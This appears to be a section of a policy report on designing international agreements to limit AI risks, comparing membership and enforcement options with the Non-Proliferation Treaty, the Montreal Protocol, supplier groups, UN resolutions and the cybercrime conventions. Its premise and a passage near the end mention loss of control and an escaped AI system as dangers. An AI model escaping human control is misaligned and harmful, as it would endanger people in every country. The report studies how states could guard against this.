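An agreement to prevent loss of control of AI would start with a few states but may have to add more. Scher and colleagues argue that if the United States and China lead a halt to advanced AI development, it must extend to every country, because otherwise the less cautious ones would keep going. Finke expects members to put pressure on any outside country that might build advanced AI, because a disaster could affect all of humanity.

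### One membership or several

Separate agreements can each include only the countries they need. The nuclear-armed countries could deal with nuclear command among themselves, while 193 countries accepted rules on pathogens. If one treaty covered all five dangers and every member had to accept all of it, it would need every country that could cause any of them, and so at least as many members as the largest separate agreement.

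A larger membership is harder to recruit and tends to weaken an agreement's terms. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, argues that a successful treaty must get countries to join, comply, and change their behaviour a great deal. Fixing one of these often makes another worse. After the United States refused to ratify the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, Canada and Japan demanded easier terms before they would ratify it, so keeping them in meant accepting smaller emissions cuts.

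Barrett blames part of the Kyoto Protocol's failure on its breadth. The protocol put six types of greenhouse gas under one limit so that countries could cut whichever was cheapest. But a penalty that would work for one gas may be useless for another, and the part of a single treaty that is hardest to enforce limits how well the whole treaty can be enforced. Barrett recommends separate, linked agreements on different gases and industries. For example, a treaty with its own trade penalties, like the one on ozone, might have controlled three industrial gases better.

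The same reasoning favours separate AI agreements, with two exceptions. First, a broad treaty can give members different duties, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty does for countries with and without nuclear weapons. Second, a broad limit on training could start with few members while chips are scarce. If the United States and China stopped training more capable models and kept chips from everyone else, people trying to make pathogens in 190 other countries would still have the models that developers had already published, but no better ones to copy.

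### Restraint in return for technology

The Non-Proliferation Treaty divides its members into two classes. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China, which had exploded a nuclear device before 1967, could keep their weapons. All the other members promised never to acquire any and to accept inspections. In return, the treaty recognised their right to peaceful nuclear energy and provided for help with it, and the five agreed to negotiate in good faith on disarmament.

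The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 members, counting North Korea, whose withdrawal is disputed. South Africa dismantled its six bombs and joined in 1991. But India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006 after announcing that it had left. So most countries joined, but the ones that most wanted a bomb stayed out or left. India has long objected that the treaty lets five countries keep nuclear weapons while forbidding them to others.

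Later AI agreements could offer a similar exchange. Wasil and colleagues note that the OPCW also helps its members with peaceful chemistry, and suggest that an AI agreement could share safe uses of the technology. Members might get cheap access to advanced models, or computing power for hospitals and universities. Model access has the advantage of being easier to withdraw than a nuclear reactor, because a developer that keeps the model on its own computers can end a customer's access in seconds.

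The same thing might put a government off. In 2026 the United States applied export controls to two of Anthropic's models and took them off the market for weeks, according to the Washington think tank Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). A country that had built its health service around one of those models would have had to find a replacement. A government could also turn down the offer and use open-weight Chinese models, which are free and only months behind the best ones.

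### Controls by suppliers

Supplier groups try to keep outsiders from getting what they need to build weapons. The Nuclear Suppliers Group began after India tested a nuclear device in 1974, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Its members tell each other when they refuse a sale, so that the buyer cannot simply go to another member. Since 1992 they have generally refused to sell reactors or fuel to any country not recognised as a nuclear-weapon state unless inspectors can check all of its nuclear sites.

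In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group made an exception for India, allowing it to buy nuclear technology from abroad without joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty or giving up its bombs. Supporters thought this would bring India closer to following the rules, but it also showed other countries that a country outside the treaty could get its main reward.

Suppliers also have a weakest-link problem. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands in the 1970s, helped Pakistan build a bomb, and later ran a network that sold nuclear equipment to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Malaysia was not in the suppliers' group, and a factory there made centrifuge parts for Libya. In October 2003 Western governments stopped a ship carrying some of them.

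Advanced AI chips currently suit this method better than centrifuge parts did, because so few companies can make them. A group with the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would include most of the important suppliers. But China is developing its own chips, and if it sold them freely, those five could no longer deny advanced chips to anyone. Published models are harder to control, because a supplier group would have to include every country whose developers might release one.

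### Trade with outsiders

The Montreal Protocol on ozone gave countries a reason to join by restricting trade with those that stayed out. Under UNEP's *Article 4*, members had to stop importing the main CFCs from non-members from 1990 and stop exporting to them from 1993. They also planned to ban products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. A non-member could still trade normally if the members found that it was following the rules.

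A ban of this kind becomes more powerful as more countries join. Suppose a country saves 10 million dollars a year by staying out, and its trade in CFCs and refrigerators is worth 25 million a year. If members account for a fifth of that trade, staying out costs it 5 million, so it stays out. If they account for three-fifths, staying out costs it 15 million, so it does better to join. Joining becomes the better choice once members account for more than 40 per cent of the trade (10 ÷ 25). Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* describes such a tipping point, after which other countries had little choice about joining.

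Every UN member has now joined the protocol. Barrett wrote in 2008 that the parties had never needed to impose the trade ban, because the threat was enough. But they have held their own members to it. UNEP's *Decision XXII/16* found South Korea in breach for exporting about 55 tonnes of a newer group of chemicals in 2008 and 2009 to a country that had not accepted the amendment covering them. South Korea stopped such exports.

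The treaty also worked because substitutes for CFCs were available and rich countries paid poorer ones for the cost of switching, contributing 2.27 billion dollars by July 2007. *Earth stewardship*, a paper on environmental policy, credits the trade threat only "in part" for the treaty's success. It also discusses economist William Nordhaus's proposal for a climate club, whose members would give each other trade benefits unavailable to outsiders.

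Such a scheme could treat AI chips the way the ozone treaty treated CFCs, since a customs officer can recognise a shipment of chips. Goods made with AI would be much harder to ban. The ozone negotiators considered banning products made with CFCs but not containing any, such as electronics cleaned with them, but experts found that this was not feasible. A customs officer would find it even harder to tell whether an engineer had used a forbidden model to design a pump.

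A threat must also be believable. Barrett points out that harsher trade penalties cost the countries that impose them more, and that others are less likely to expect those countries to follow through. Even a great power may give way to a credible threat. When the United States broke world trade rules with tariffs on imported steel in 2002, the European Union prepared tariffs on politically sensitive American goods such as Florida citrus fruit. President George W. Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the European ones were due to start. But the European Union was enforcing rules that the United States had already accepted. Countries that tried to punish the United States or China for refusing to join an AI treaty would have no such rules to rely on, and might start a trade war.

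### An order from the Security Council

Khan's network showed that private traders could spread nuclear technology through countries with weak laws. On 28 April 2004 the Security Council responded with Resolution 1540, which binds every UN member, including those outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It requires governments to do three things:

- give no help to non-state actors seeking nuclear, chemical or biological weapons;
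- make it a crime for such actors to make, acquire or use them;
- guard dangerous materials and control their export.

This avoids the problem of recruiting members, because no country has to join. But many of the governments it binds lack the customs officers or laboratory inspectors to enforce their laws, even though nearly every country has sent the Council at least one report on those laws. A committee helps match countries that need assistance with others that can give it. A resolution also cannot be enforced in territory that no government controls. Islamic State drove the authorities out of parts of Syria and Iraq, where it made and used mustard gas.

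Some governments also objected to 15 countries making laws for all the others. The same complaint arose when the Council debated climate change in 2007. Barrett reports that many countries outside the Council were angry because they thought the subject belonged in the General Assembly, where every country has one vote.

The resolution also requires countries to control exports of technology on their national control lists, so a country that listed dangerous AI models would have to control their export. The Council could go further and order every government to regulate models that give serious help with pathogens. That would need nine votes and no veto from the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France. Any of those five could block rules that limited its own AI, so such an order is much more likely to work against terrorists than against governments.

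### The two cybercrime conventions

A few countries wrote a treaty on cybercrime and then invited everyone else to join. The Council of Europe negotiated its Convention on Cybercrime with the United States, Canada, Japan and South Africa, and opened it for signature in Budapest in November 2001. The convention requires members to outlaw offences such as breaking into computers and to help each other collect electronic evidence.

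Meyer, in *The first international treaty on AI governance*, counted 76 parties in December 2024, and a few more have joined since. But China, Russia, India, Indonesia and Egypt had not signed, and membership in Asia and Africa was patchy. This left large gaps in the coverage of a treaty against a crime that people can commit from anywhere.

Meyer's explanation is that governments want to help write the treaties they join. In December 2019 the General Assembly voted by 79 to 60 to start work on a new cybercrime treaty, which Russia had proposed and the United States and the European Union opposed. The Assembly adopted the text five years later, without a vote. About 70 countries, including China and Russia but not the United States, signed it when it opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025. It needs 40 ratifications to take effect.

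So after almost 25 years there are two treaties, and neither includes all the major powers. Exclusion from the original talks only partly explains this, because Russia also objected to the Budapest text itself, especially a clause on access to data stored in another country. The earlier treaty was still useful. Its members used it for two decades while the rest of the world had nothing similar, and the drafters of the UN treaty borrowed many of its provisions.

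Meyer fears the same split over the Council of Europe's AI convention, which the Council's 46 members negotiated with 11 observer states. Countries in Africa, Asia and Latin America that had no part in the talks may see little reason to accept it. Meyer cites a UN report that found seven countries had adopted all of the main international texts on AI governance and 118 had adopted none.

Rival groups of countries are already forming. In 2026 Xi opened a World AI Cooperation Organization, which the Center for American Progress describes as China's answer to Pax Silica, an American-led group on AI supply chains. Two separate groups can be useful for sharing technology, but they cannot easily maintain a common limit on AI training if each fears that the other will relax its rules.

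### Starting with the United States and China

Two countries can reach an agreement that a larger group would block, as the United States and China did with their 2024 statement on nuclear decisions. Sullivan, who worked on it, recalls that Russia had opposed similar wording in larger forums. China was reluctant to disagree openly with Russia, and the negotiations took more than a year. That is slow for a simple promise that neither side found burdensome, but the larger forums had produced nothing comparable.

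The United States and China also have most of the means, including about nine-tenths of the AI supercomputing power counted in a partial 2025 survey. An agreement on loss of control currently needs these two members most. Scher and colleagues expect that once the two agreed, nearly all other countries would join, either to gain security and access to AI or because of sanctions. This is plausible for countries that depend on American or Chinese technology, but less certain for Russia, which has been under heavy sanctions since 2022 without changing course.

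The Center for American Progress argues that the two governments need only a shared interest, and that trust is unnecessary. China's leaders probably worry less about their own AI companies than about an American company that rushes out a model it cannot control. Such a model could cause chaos in China and threaten the Communist Party's hold on power. In September 2026 the Center proposed five modest steps:

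- an emergency line for urgent warnings about AI;
- a shared definition of a "genuine security threat", to keep safety apart from commercial rivalry;
- a working group on slowing development;
- open publication of research on controlling AI;
- a joint statement by the two presidents.

Publishing safety research is the step that depends least on the other side, because it is a best-shot problem. If an American laboratory finds a better way to control a model, Chinese developers can use it in the open-weight models they release, and everyone who uses those models benefits. The Center therefore suggests that the United States might publish some of this research even if China published nothing.

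Slowing down is different, since each side waits for the other. US Treasury Secretary Bessent said on 8 September that the United States could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause". A few days earlier, Chinese state television had posted conditions for talks, including a demand that any American rules apply first to America's own companies. The two countries have since set up a channel for AI incidents, which resembles the Center's first step, but they have not agreed to slow down.

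### Starting with everyone

The UN General Assembly has begun work on the alternative, which is to include every state. In August 2025 it created, without a vote, an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 experts serve for three years and report annually on AI's capabilities and risks. The dialogue is open to every UN member, with meetings planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027.

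Neither body can impose a limit, and both deal only with non-military AI, which leaves out two of the five dangers in the table. The United States also objects to the panel. The Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. China, Russia and America's European allies voted in favour.

Countries without advanced AI have reasons to want an agreement that includes every country from the start. An escaped AI system or an engineered disease could reach them as easily as the United States or China, yet they would have no vote in an agreement between those two governments. A limit on training could also let two countries keep the best models while forbidding everyone else to catch up. The Non-Proliferation Treaty gives them grounds for suspicion, since the five recognised nuclear powers still have their weapons more than half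 a century after promising to negotiate disarmament. Many of these governments also care more about getting AI for their schools and farms than about superintelligence.

A country's consent matters most where its weak enforcement could undermine the agreement. A government that had no say in a treaty on pathogens may put little effort into inspecting its laboratories, and the United States and China cannot inspect every laboratory themselves. An agreement on nuclear command does not need the consent of countries without nuclear weapons. The membership table therefore supports starting with two countries on nuclear command and loss of control, and with all countries on pathogens and cybercrime.

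Widening an agreement that two countries have started is the harder problem. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain negotiated a ban on nuclear tests in the air, under water and in space, and then opened it to all countries. More than 100 signed within months. France and China, which most needed to be included, refused to sign. China tested its first bomb in the open air in 1964 and continued open-air tests until 1980.

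The United States and the Soviet Union let other countries change the text of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In August 1967 they presented identical drafts to a committee of mostly smaller powers. Over the next few months the other members won a stronger promise of peaceful technology, a duty to negotiate on disarmament, and an initial term of 25 years instead of an unlimited one. India sat on that committee and still refused to sign, so including a country in the negotiations does not guarantee that it will join.

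An AI agreement could also give other countries a say in decisions after they join. The IAEA has 178 members but a board of only 35. Wasil and colleagues write that 13 of those seats go to countries with advanced nuclear technology, and that the full membership elects the other 22 with a balance between regions. Scher and colleagues prefer a small executive council for their proposed agreement, so that it can change the rules quickly.
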